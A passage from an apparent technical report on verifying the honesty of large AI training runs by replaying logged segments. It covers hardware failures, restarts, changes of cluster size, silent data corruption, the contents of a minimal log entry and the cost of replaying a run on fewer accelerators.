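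The simulator helps engineers tell whether two splits differ because of rounding or a bug. But it removes the divided sums instead of reproducing them, so an inspector could not use it to match the record of an ordinary 8-way split. A developer could train with the simulator from the start, but every rank would then do the work of all eight.

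## What do failures, restarts and changes of cluster size do to the record?

Failures turn a long training run into a series of attempts. After most failures the developer goes back to a checkpoint and repeats some steps, so the record contains both the steps that led to the final model and steps that were discarded. An inspector can replay both kinds if the developer has logged how each attempt ran. The hardest case is a hardware error that nobody noticed at the time, because the replay will then not match the record exactly, even if the developer kept the record honestly.

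### How often large runs fail

*SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts the failure rate of Meta's Llama 3 training in 2024 at one every 2.78 hours on 16,000 GPUs. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs that had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, or roughly one every 2.6 hours if each server held eight GPUs. Hardware caused 78% of the interruptions, most often the GPUs' memory. The job still spent 95% to 97% of its time on useful training.

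Larger clusters lose much more time to failures. On about 100,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues put the interval between failures at 18 minutes. Restarting the whole job took up to ten of those minutes, which left 44% of the time for training.

The *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* gives a much better figure, an availability of 98.48% over the 30-day run. Availability here means the share of time that contributed to the final model, so it excludes recovery time and time spent on work that was lost in a failure. The missing 1.52% is about 11 hours. Meituan counted 20 faults, which makes an average of 33 minutes per fault. Recovery took less than ten of those minutes, and much of the rest was presumably repeated work. Twenty faults in a month is far below Meta's rate, but the two companies may have counted different things.

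At Meta's rate for 32,000 GPUs, the example run on 1,024 servers would have about 235 interruptions in 100 days. With a checkpoint every 100 steps, each interruption would discard 50 steps on average, or about 12,000 in total, on top of the 864,000 steps that the run keeps.

### One failure, step by step

Suppose the example run has just saved a checkpoint after step 50,000.

1. During step 50,064, the memory of one accelerator fails. Its replica cannot finish its gradient, and the other 63 replicas wait for it.
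2. A collective exceeds its time limit, and the training software stops the job. The results of steps 50,001 to 50,063 existed only in the accelerators' memory, so they are gone.
3. The scheduler replaces the broken server with a spare, and NCCL sets up new connections among all 8,192 ranks.
4. Every rank loads its part of the checkpoint, including the random-number states and the data position.
5. The cluster repeats steps 50,001 to 50,063 and carries on from there.

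The repeated steps give the same bits only if the additions happen in the same order as before. A restart can change that order, because PyTorch resets its gradient buckets and NCCL may arrange its rings differently if the spare server is elsewhere in the network.

Restarts also matter to the inspector because every replay begins with one, while the original cluster may have passed through the same checkpoint without stopping. If the restart code has a bug, an honest replay will fail. Zhou and colleagues list a case at ByteDance in which a resumed run diverged because the restart had overwritten the optimizer's step counter. Engineers needed three days to find the cause.

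After a failure, the developer can also test for such bugs without running extra steps, since the repeated steps should produce the same hashes as the first time. Donaghy and colleagues could use this test each time they restarted Open-1B, which they trained in seven overlapping segments.

### Which attempt counts

The declared trajectory is the chain of steps that leads from the initial weights to the final model. The inspector finds it by working backwards from the final model, tracing each attempt to the checkpoint it started from, then to the earlier attempt that produced that checkpoint, until they reach the first step. The table shows three attempts from the example run.

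| Attempt | Layout and data | Steps it ran | Why it ended | Steps that count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 64 replicas | 46,401 to 50,063 | An accelerator failed | 46,401 to 50,000 |
| 8 | 63 replicas | 50,001 to 53,440 | The loss spiked | 50,001 to 53,300 |
| 9 | 64 replicas, 400 batches skipped | 53,301 onward | Still running | 53,301 onward |

The inspector has to replay the second version of steps 50,001 to 50,063, which attempt 8 ran on 63 replicas. A replay with attempt 7's layout would reproduce a state that the run discarded.

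The developer should still log the discarded steps. The example run's 12,000 discarded steps took about 60 times as much computation as the whole of Open-1B. If nobody checked them, a developer could report invented failures and use the time to train something else. Some of the weight snapshots in Shavit's design would also come from discarded steps, and without a log the developer could not account for those snapshots.

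For each discarded stretch, the log must record the starting checkpoint, the settings, the last completed step, the reason the stretch ended and a hash of the training state after every step. The developer has to send each hash out of the cluster as soon as it is computed, or it will be lost with the failed job. The inspector can then include discarded steps in the random draw. If the restart kept the same layout and order of addition, the hashes from the discarded steps and from their rerun should be identical, and one replay checks both.

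Developers sometimes discard much more than one checkpoint interval of work. During an earlier run of Open-1B, the gradients began to rise slowly after about 116 billion tokens. Donaghy and colleagues traced this to an attention kernel that gave zero gradients for the queries, and the released model comes from a later run with the kernel fixed. An inspector who wants to know a developer's total computation would have to count both runs.

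### When the number of replicas changes

If no spare server is available, the developer may continue with fewer replicas, as in attempt 8. A step's 2,048 sequences do not divide evenly among 63 replicas. The developer could give 33 sequences to 32 of the replicas and 32 to the other 31, which keeps the batch the same and changes only how the sum is grouped. It could instead give each replica 32, which shrinks the batch to 2,016. The gradient would then be an average over different data, and an inspector who assumed the full batch would compute a gradient that differs from the developer's by far more than rounding error.

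The log therefore has to contain the number of replicas, the sequences each one processed and the number the software divided the total by. With this information, an inspector cluster can imitate 63 virtual ranks as easily as 64. A run that used CertiSum would need less logged information, because its sums do not depend on the number of replicas.

Even with a data loader like Open-1B's, which keeps the text in the same order on any number of GPUs, the microbatches should divide evenly among the GPUs. A step in the main part of that run has 288 microbatches, which divide evenly among 48 GPUs (six each) or 32 (nine each), but not among 40.

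Google changes the cluster size automatically. According to its Gemini 2.5 report (2025), training continues on the remaining groups of TPUs when one group fails. The change delays training by tens of seconds instead of ten minutes or more, and the run then continues at about 97% of full speed until the group returns. At that scale, hardware failures interrupted the run several times an hour, so the layout must have changed very often.

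### When a replica misses a step

Ordinary data parallelism needs every replica in every step. *SPARe* (2026) writes the gradient as

g = (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N) / N,

where N is the number of replicas and gᵢ is the gradient from replica i. If one term is missing, the software cannot complete the sum and training stops. Fault-tolerant schemes relax this rule in various ways, and *FailBench* (2026) compares eight mechanisms for surviving crashes across seven ways of distributing the work. An inspector cannot assume that two developers recover from a failure in the same way.

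Salpekar and colleagues built a system for 100,000 GPUs in which the run has 10 to 20 replicas of several thousand GPUs each. When a GPU fails, only its replica goes offline. The others rebuild the ring that connects them and continue, so the run stalls for three minutes instead of ten, and the share of time spent on useful training rises from 44% to 80%.

A returning replica catches up without making the others wait. Suppose replica 3 comes back when the healthy replicas are about to train step 100. While they compute, replica 3 copies the state after step 99 from one of them. At the end of the step, it contributes a gradient of zero, receives the same total as the others and applies the same update. All the replicas then begin step 101 with identical weights.

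This is efficient, but it makes the result of a step depend on which replicas took part. Suppose three replicas have gradients of 4, 8 and 6 for some weight, and a fourth sends zero because it is catching up. The sum is 18, so the average is 6 if divided by three and 4.5 if divided by four. Including the fourth replica also affects rounding, even though adding zero changes no number. A ring of four splits the gradient array into four segments and a ring of three splits it into three, so many sums start at a different replica and add the gradients in a different order. The log must therefore record whether a replica was absent or sent zero.

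The inspector also cannot work out which replicas contributed to a step from the time of the failure. A replica can fail when only some of the others have received its gradient. The replicas that completed the exchange move on to the next step, and the rest rejoin later by copying the state of those that moved on. The trajectory follows the replicas with the highest step number, and their last update may include the gradient of a replica that failed before the step ended.

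Failures also change the data order. Meta's rule is to train on every batch exactly once, so a replica that returns resumes its own data where it stopped. Text that would have entered the run at step 100 may enter at step 130. The amount of data per step also varies. Salpekar and colleagues found that adjusting the learning rate by a square-root rule smoothed the resulting fluctuations, so a replay needs the adjusted learning rate as well. In their tests on 256 GPUs, the missing contributions had no significant effect on the final model.

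With a failure every 18 minutes and steps of about 20 seconds, roughly five out of six 100-step segments would contain at least one failure. The system already saves the data position of every GPU after each step, which provides part of the necessary log.

### Skipped batches, new settings and new software

A sudden rise in the loss can damage a model, and developers often respond by returning to an earlier checkpoint and skipping some data. PaLM's developers restarted about 100 steps before each spike and skipped 200 to 500 batches. After such a skip, step numbers and batch numbers no longer match. In attempt 9, step 53,301 uses the batch originally meant for step 53,701. An inspector with the right checkpoint and dataset will still fail to reproduce the segment unless the log lists the skipped range.

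A written rule is easier to replay than an engineer's decision, provided that the rule is complete. Open-1B's software is described as skipping five optimizer steps whenever the gradient norm exceeded 5. Donaghy and colleagues report that this happened twice, at steps 1,782 and 43,737, for a total of ten skipped steps. But the largest norm in the run, 7.06 at step 247, did not trigger a skip. The actual rule must have exempted the start of training or taken effect later. A replay program written from the description alone would diverge from the original run at step 247. The log should therefore contain each decision as well as the code that made it.

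Developers can easily forget to record a change of settings, though recording it is simple. While training the larger of its two models, Poolside found that one all-reduce in the last layer was adding gradients in bfloat16 and that the rounding errors were destabilizing the run, so it switched that operation to 32-bit format. If a developer does this partway through a run, one changed line in a configuration file can alter every later bit, and the inspector has to know the first step to which the new line applied.

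A training run can stay bit-for-bit identical after a software update. Zhou and colleagues could match runs exactly even when their code was several revisions apart, but they warn that a single library upgrade can break a match. A developer can check whether an update changes the results by repeating a few steps from the same checkpoint with the old and new versions.

### A minimal record entry

The developer could start a new entry each time the job restarts or any of the fields below changes. The examples describe attempt 8.

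| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Step range | 50,001 to 53,440, from the checkpoint after step 50,000; steps after 53,300 discarded because of a loss spike |
| Layout | 8-way tensor split, 16 pipeline stages, 63 replicas, one sequence per microbatch |
| Participating ranks | All ranks except replica 17; for each step, any replica that was absent or sent zero |
| Order of addition | Algorithm, rings or trees, channels and gradient buckets for each collective |
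| Software version | Hash of the complete software image, with the kernels it selected |
| Data position | Position in the shared stream, the rule that assigns sequences to ranks, and any skipped batches |
| Settings | Hash of the configuration file, with every change made by hand |
| Results | Hash of the training state after each step |

The per-step entries take little storage. Over 864,000 steps, a 32-byte hash per step takes 28 MB, and one bit per replica per step to mark which replicas took part takes another 7 MB. The developer must commit to each entry before the inspector draws any segments. Otherwise, the developer could wait for a replay to fail and then look for a layout or an absent replica that explains the result.

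### When the hardware makes a mistake

A complete log cannot help if an accelerator computes a wrong result without raising an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. Error-correcting codes protect an accelerator's memory but not its arithmetic circuits. If such an error enters the declared trajectory, the developer's record will not match the correct result computed by the inspector's healthy accelerators. An exact comparison exposes all of these errors, while a comparison with a tolerance would let many small ones through.

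*Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs during 35 million GPU-hours of monitored training at ByteDance. Most had raised no alarm in the training software. Corruption and other numerical problems interrupted Meta's 32,000-GPU job 37 times, and its engineers traced all 37 interruptions to seven servers. In one case, 32 neighboring weights out of two trillion had jumped above ten million.

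The Gemini 2.5 report describes how Google's system checks for suspected corruption. It immediately repeats any step with suspicious measurements and compares checksums from each device. It repeated about 0.25% of steps, and 6% of those repeats revealed a real hardware error. At the same rates, the example run would repeat about 2,200 steps and find about 130 errors. Each repeat adds another attempt to the log, so the developer has to record which result it kept.

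Faulty accelerators are hard to find because they usually work. Lei and colleagues ran the same small training job 50 times on a faulty accelerator, and only one run went wrong. Zheng and colleagues studied 23 defective GPUs by replaying the work that had exposed them. Some gave a wrong result in every replay, and others in as few as one in 100 million. Many errors appear only with particular input numbers. Standard stress tests missed more than 60% of the defective devices. OpGuard, ByteDance's tool for comparing runs, found 21 machines with this problem, all of which had passed the manufacturer's health checks before the job began. Testing hardware only when it is new would also miss many faults, since about 40% of those that Zheng and colleagues tracked appeared around a year after installation.

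In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained models on healthy machines and on machines that a cloud company had withdrawn for silent corruption, meaning errors the machines don't report. Most of the errors were small, but the models still drifted toward different weights.

Poolside's experience suggests that some finished runs contain errors of this kind. During one run, a single machine corrupted so much arithmetic that the gradient norm reached about a million. Poolside had also used the machine in earlier runs, where its errors caused only subtle symptoms. An exact replay of those runs could fail even though Poolside had recorded them honestly.

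Poolside's hash comparisons between replicas catch errors that affect only one replica's copy of the weights, such as an error during the optimizer's update. But if an accelerator corrupts a gradient before the all-reduce, the error enters the total that every replica receives. All the copies are then wrong in the same way, so their hashes still match. Catching such an error requires computing the same gradient a second time.

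### Telling corruption from a false declaration

If a replay doesn't match the record, repeating it on other accelerators can rule out a fault in the inspector's own cluster, but it can't show whether the developer lied or its hardware failed. In either case, healthy accelerators will keep giving the same result, which will differ from the recorded one. ByteDance met a version of this problem when a fault that had appeared on 1,024 machines did not recur in a replay on 512, because the smaller group did not include the faulty machine.

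The location of the first difference is more informative. Corruption begins in one operation on one device, whose inputs are still correct. If the developer secretly replaced a training sequence, the replay will differ from the first layer onward, because the inputs are different. To find where the first difference occurs, the inspector needs hashes from inside the step. Zheng and colleagues hash the tensors that pass between pipeline stages when they search for a faulty GPU, which slows training by 3%. The example run would have about 61,000 such tensors per step, counting both directions. At 32 bytes each, the hashes for the whole run would take up 1.7 TB, less than a single checkpoint. If the input to stage 9 matched and its output did not, the inspector would know that the problem arose in that stage's eight accelerators, in one replica, on one microbatch.

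A developer could imitate this pattern by altering a few numbers inside a stage, so the best evidence is the accelerator itself. All the faults that Lei and colleagues found recurred on the same devices, so the inspector can ask for the suspect accelerator and run the same operation on it with the same inputs. One faulty GPU gave only three kinds of wrong answer in 920,000 attempts at the same multiplication. If the device produces exactly the wrong value that explains the recorded state, the developer is very unlikely to be lying. Failing to reproduce the error proves much less, because the fault may be rare. With 300 repeats, the inspector would have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that appears in 1% of attempts, but would need 300 million repeats to have the same chance of seeing one that appears once in 100 million.

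### Could "hardware fault" become a standing excuse?

A developer could hide cheating by blaming a mismatch on hardware corruption, if the inspector accepted that explanation without evidence. One excused segment of 100 steps covers 204,800 sequences, far more than a developer would need to plant a backdoor. But an inspector who treats every mismatch as cheating will sometimes wrongly accuse an honest developer. At the rate that Lei and colleagues measured, a 100-step segment of the example run has about a one in 850 chance of containing a corruption incident. If the inspector draws 230 segments at random, the chance that at least one contains an incident is about 24%, assuming the developer does nothing to detect corruption. The chance could be higher, since an undetected faulty device would keep making errors.

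The developer can greatly reduce this risk by catching corruption during training, while it can still return to a clean checkpoint. Lei and colleagues' system flags suspicious results as they appear, then recomputes them when the GPU would otherwise be idle. It slowed training by 0.86%. LongCat-Flash's software recomputes part of the attention layers' backward pass and compares the results bit by bit. Both methods need deterministic operations, which an exact replay requires anyway. Zheng and colleagues report that making training deterministic at ByteDance changed the time per step by no more than 0.01%.

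After Lei and colleagues installed their system, it caught 18 cases of corruption, and other tests found only one more. If that is close to the true number of misses, an honest developer with similar protection would face an unexplained mismatch in about 1.5% of audits with 230 draws. An inspector could then reasonably require such protection in advance and treat a mismatch as a failed check unless the developer can identify the device and operation responsible. If the developer can't, the inspector could replay the neighboring segments and others that used the same accelerators before deciding. A hardware fault should show up in those segments more often than chance would predict, and several unexplained mismatches on unrelated devices would be hard to blame on hardware.

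## Which parts of the layout must the inspector keep?

If the developer used ordinary deterministic training, the inspector must reproduce every split that divides a sum, but it can do this in software. The only hardware it normally has to match is the type of accelerator. If the developer used layout-invariant training, the inspector can choose most of the layout itself.

### The answer for each feature

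In the table, "free" means the inspector may change the feature. "Imitate" means the inspector may use fewer devices but must keep the original shapes, groups and order of additions. "Have" means the inspector needs the same hardware. The last column describes CertiSum.

| Feature | Ordinary deterministic training | Layout-invariant training |
|---|---|---|
| Number of replicas | Imitate | Free |
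| Microbatch size and order | Imitate | Free, if no block of numbers with a shared scale crosses a boundary |
| Tensor split | Imitate | Free, on the same condition |
| Context split | Imitate | Free, on the same condition |
| Expert split | Imitate, including the order in which tokens arrive | Untested |
| Pipeline stages | Free, apart from tied embeddings, the gradient norm and the order of microbatches | Probably free, but untested |
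| Optimizer sharding | Free, apart from the gradient norm | Free, if the norm is exact |
| Algorithm for collectives | Imitate, or have the same switches if they add in an unknown order | Free |
| Gradient buckets | Imitate, if a gradient's position affects its order of addition, as in a ring | Free |
| Kernels | Have the same type of accelerator and run the same software | Free among kernels that meet CertiSum's conditions for exactness |

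In both columns, the inspector must also keep the original batches and random choices, and any rule the developer applied separately to each rank or microbatch. Changing any of these would change the calculation, not just its rounding.

The best evidence on pipeline stages comes from *FlexTrain* (Cai, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a system that lets training jobs use idle GPUs in a shared cluster. Changing the number of pipeline stages during training left the loss identical to the last bit, while changing the number of replicas made it visibly diverge. FlexTrain therefore mainly adjusts the number of pipeline stages. It does not change the tensor, context or expert split, because Cai and colleagues considered this complicated and likely to add communication inside each layer. They report only losses, so the weights could still differ slightly.

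The inspector can shard the optimizer differently from the original run, because Adam updates each weight separately and it doesn't matter which accelerator does the work. But the inspector has to compute the gradient norm from the same groups of gradients as the original run. If the example run shards its gradients across all 8,192 ranks, there are 8,192 groups of about 49 million gradients each.

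A mistake in these groups could go unnoticed for a long time, because the norm rarely affects the update. In Open-1B, Donaghy and colleagues found that the norm exceeded the limit in only 0.16% of steps after the first 1,300. If such steps occur independently, about 15% of 100-step segments contain at least one. A replay program with the wrong groups could therefore pass several tests and then fail on an honest segment.

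### Replaying the example run on 128 accelerators

The inspector keeps the 8-way tensor split and the 16 pipeline stages, and treats the 64 replicas as virtual ranks. If the inspector's servers also have eight accelerators each, every tensor split stays inside one server, as it probably did in the original run.

For each step, the inspector does the following:

1. It sends the first replica's 32 microbatches through the pipeline in their original order. Each stage adds their gradients to one 32-bit total.
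2. Each stage starts a new total for the next replica, and combines finished totals in the order the original cluster used.
3. After the last replica, the inspector computes the gradient norm from the original 8,192 groups.
4. It runs the optimizer, cuts the new state into the original pieces and compares their hashes with the record.

The memory needed for the second item depends on how the original cluster added the replicas' gradients. If it used recursive doubling, the pairwise method that Open-1B's cluster used, the inspector can keep a stack of unfinished totals, as TreeFold does. The stack is largest when the 64th replica finishes. It then holds six totals, covering 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 replicas, plus the new gradient. At 1.6 TB each, these seven items take about 11 TB, or 88 GB per accelerator.

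This does not fit on a 141 GB accelerator that also holds the rest of the training state and the activations, so the six waiting totals go to host memory. Over a step, each accelerator sends about 790 GB to host memory and reads the same amount back. At 26 GB per second, the two transfers together take about a minute, but the accelerators can do most of this while they compute the next replica's gradients. A step therefore takes little more than the 439 seconds calculated earlier, and a segment of 100 steps takes about 12 hours.

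### Replaying it on eight accelerators

An inspector with a single server can keep the 8-way tensor split and run the 16 pipeline stages one at a time. The weights do not change during a step, so the inspector can finish one stage's work on the whole batch before loading the next stage.

1. The inspector loads the first stage's weights, runs all 2,048 microbatches forward through its eight layers, and saves the outputs.
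2. It does the same for the other 15 stages, using the saved outputs of each stage as the inputs to the next.
3. It then works backward from the last stage. For each microbatch, it recomputes the stage's forward pass from the saved input and runs the backward pass. It adds the gradients in groups of 32 and combines the 64 totals in the original order.
4. When it has the gradients for every stage, it computes the norm and updates the weights one stage at a time.

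This order of work saves memory because the inspector needs the seven gradient totals for only one stage at a time. Those totals take 88 GB per accelerator, the stage's bfloat16 weights take 6 GB, and one microbatch's activations take 2.3 GB, so everything fits on an H200.

The rest goes to disk. The 32-bit weights and Adam's averages take 4.8 TB, and the saved outputs take another 4.1 TB, since each microbatch produces 134 MB at each of the 15 boundaries between stages. Each step moves about 30 TB to or from the disks, or roughly 3 GB per second, which a few fast drives can sustain.

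The main drawback is that re-execution takes longer, because the inspector has one-sixteenth as many accelerators as the original run and recomputing the forward pass adds another third to the work.

| Accelerators | What the inspector runs in turn | Time per step | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | Replicas | 7.3 minutes | 12 hours |
| 8 | Replicas and pipeline stages | 2.6 hours | 11 days |
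| 1 | Replicas, pipeline stages and tensor ranks | 21 hours | 12 weeks |

The single-accelerator row assumes that switching between tensor ranks takes no time, so its replay time is a lower limit. At the speeds in the table, 230 replays of 100 steps would take about four months on 128 accelerators and almost seven years on eight. A single server is therefore suitable for a few spot checks, or for cases where the developer saves checkpoints much more often.

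### Is one model replica the smallest practical unit?

One replica is the most convenient size for an inspector cluster because it holds the complete model and can run the developer's software with few changes beyond the handling of the sum over replicas. But the plan for eight accelerators uses only a sixteenth of a replica, and an auditor can replay Open-1B on one device because the GPUs that trained it did not share the work inside a layer.

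A better candidate for the smallest unit is the group of accelerators that exchange data inside a layer. The virtual ranks in this group are the only ones the inspector would have to switch between in the middle of a layer. In the example run, the group is the eight accelerators of one tensor split. If the run also split each sequence four ways, the group would have 32 accelerators.

In a mixture-of-experts model, the group can be larger than what looks like one replica, because developers often spread the experts over ranks that process separate parts of the batch. None of these ranks then has the complete model, and tokens move among them in every expert layer. The inspector has to run the whole group together or imitate the exchanges.

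The inspector needs even this group only because of limits in existing software. As the table shows, one accelerator could in principle replay the example run by acting as all eight tensor ranks. The accelerator would have to be a compatible model with enough storage for the training state, and each step would take almost a day.

### Checking that two layouts compute the same function

If the inspector's program leaves out a collective or divides by the wrong number of tokens, an honest replay will fail. Such mistakes are common. In *TrainVerify*, Lu, Miao and colleagues (2025) counted 79 bugs in how three training systems divided work among accelerators. They built a tool that can prove a parallel plan free of many such bugs before it runs.

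The tool compares the plan with a definition of the same model for a single device. If f is the single-device model and g is the parallel version, the two are equivalent when

g(x) = f(x) for every input x.

An inspector could check both the original plan and its own against the same definition. If both pass, they are equivalent to each other.

TrainVerify first turns each program into a graph of operations that covers a full training step, including the backward pass. It then replaces the numbers with symbols. For example, if two accelerators each hold half of a weight matrix's rows, the output should be X₁W₁ + X₂W₂. A solver searches for values that would make this sum differ from XW. If the programmer forgot the all-reduce, the first accelerator would have only X₁W₁, and the solver would return values for which the two results differ.

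A direct proof for a model with hundreds of billions of weights would be far too large, so the tool cuts the graphs into short stages and checks many at once. It also shrinks the matrices, which is possible because a matrix multiplication uses the same formula for every output. A sum over 16,384 products can become a sum over two, and Lu and colleagues prove that a result for the small matrices also holds for the large ones.

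One of the plans they checked trains Llama 3 405B on 8,192 GPUs with the same layout as the example run, which has 64 replicas, an 8-way tensor split and 16 pipeline stages. The proof took 8.0 hours on a 32-core machine with 1.34 TB of memory. The proof for a plan that trains DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion weights, on 2,048 GPUs took 9.0 hours. The tool also caught all 14 real bugs that the researchers reproduced in a smaller plan, each within a minute. It found new bugs too, including one in an example program that split a sequence in two without splitting the table of positions, so the model treated the second half as the start of a sequence.

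Eight hours is short compared with a 100-day run, but the proof has important gaps. It holds only if kernels and communication libraries work correctly. The tool supports only one form of optimizer sharding and does not directly apply to Megatron, whose code doesn't provide the graphs it needs. It also lets users excuse deliberate approximations, such as a rule that restricts each token to experts on certain servers. An inspector should excuse such a rule only if both layouts apply it in the same way.

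*Verifying Computational Graphs in Production-Grade Distributed Machine Learning Frameworks* (2025) describes Scalify, a faster method for finished models. Scalify checked versions of Llama 3 and Mixtral within minutes on a six-core processor with 16 GB of memory. The tests did not include training. The paper says TrainVerify takes days for the 405-billion-weight model, which conflicts with the eight hours Lu and colleagues measured.

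### Why a proof of equivalence leaves rounding open

TrainVerify's symbols stand for real numbers, which have unlimited precision, so the tool accepts any grouping of the additions. It also accepts any schedule that leaves the mathematical result unchanged, including one that adds the microbatches in another order.

*AutoParallel* (2026) shows that equivalent layouts can still produce different losses. It describes software that searches for fast layouts and considers only those that match a single device apart from the grouping of additions. In a test with Llama 3 8B on 32 GPUs, the software's layout and a hand-designed one started from the same checkpoint and used the same data, but their losses differed by an average of 0.80% over the last 100 of 1,000 steps. Replacing the hand-designed layout's 4-way tensor and 2-way context splits with an 8-way tensor split produced a similar difference,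 0.82%.

The inspector needs a separate test of whether its replay reproduces the same bits, ideally before the real run begins. The developer could train ten steps on the full cluster with the final settings, and the inspector could replay them. This would take the developer less than two minutes and the inspector's 128 accelerators about 75 minutes. The developer could also test the groups in the gradient norm by setting the clipping limit so low that the norm affects every step.

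If the hashes differ, the two sides can use a tool like OpGuard to find the first operation that differs. A proof of equivalence helps by confirming that both programs are meant to do the same mathematics. Zhou and colleagues warn against accepting small differences instead, since a gap of 0.0001 may be harmless in a model's raw scores but may indicate a serious bug in its loss.

The two sides should repeat the rehearsal whenever the developer changes the software or the layout.

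### What the developer has to choose before training

The table lists the main choices for a run like the example.

| Choice | What it gives the inspector | Cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic kernels and archived software | The same bits on the same layout | As little as 2% of speed, plus engineering work |
| Batches and random numbers that depend only on the seed, the step and the position | The same data and random choices on any number of accelerators | Little computing time, but microbatches should divide evenly among the ranks |
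| Exchanging gradients first and then adding them in rank order | A replay with one running total of 1.6 TB | More memory and more network messages |
| No addition inside network switches | An order of addition that software can record | Slower communication |
| Tensor splits that stay inside one server | A replay on a single server | Usually little, because accelerators in one server communicate quickly |
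| A full checkpoint every 100 steps | Segments that 128 accelerators can replay in half a day | 41 petabytes of storage, if the developer keeps every checkpoint |
| A hash after every step | A way to find the first step that differs | Up to six seconds per step in Open-1B, and probably much less if the accelerators do the hashing |
| Compatible accelerators set aside for the inspector | Kernels that behave as they did in the run | 128 accelerators, or 1.6% of the original number |

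Recursive doubling is a worse choice than adding in rank order, even though both are easy to imitate. With 64 replicas, recursive doubling would require each accelerator to send its entire 12.5 GB share of the gradients six times per step, for a total of 75 GB, while a ring all-reduce sends about 25 GB. Recursive doubling also becomes slower if a failed server leaves 63 replicas.

The developer could also make the result independent of the order in which the replicas' gradients are added, without changing the rest of the arithmetic. Open-1B's attention kernel adds the contributions to each query's gradient as 64-bit integers, so the total is the same in any order. Donaghy and colleagues did not use this method between GPUs, but it could work there. Each replica would round its gradients to multiples of a small unit, and the cluster could then add them with any ring, tree or bucket arrangement.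 The inspector would need one running total of 3.2 TB. The accelerators would send twice as much data as with 32-bit gradients, and the developer would have to choose a unit small enough to preserve tiny gradients but large enough to keep the totals from overflowing.

CertiSum would free the inspector from imitating most of the layout. Its overhead of 12% to 60% is relative to ordinary 4-bit training, but a developer who wants exact replay would have to compare it with deterministic training. On the same inputs, Rhyner and colleagues found that CertiSum took 11% to 41% less time than bfloat16 training in PyTorch's deterministic mode. (That mode is not the fastest available, so the advantage over well-tuned deterministic software would probably be smaller.)

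Layout invariance is also more valuable in 4-bit training. When Rhyner and colleagues split an 8-billion-weight model across four GPUs instead of two, 18 times as many of its predicted tokens changed in MXFP4 as in bfloat16.

A developer can correct some of these choices partway through a run. It can switch to deterministic kernels or a simpler order of addition at any checkpoint, which makes every later segment easier to replay. But it cannot recover a checkpoint it never saved, or find out afterwards in what order a nondeterministic kernel added its numbers. For the steps before the change, the inspector would have to check that results match within a tolerance.
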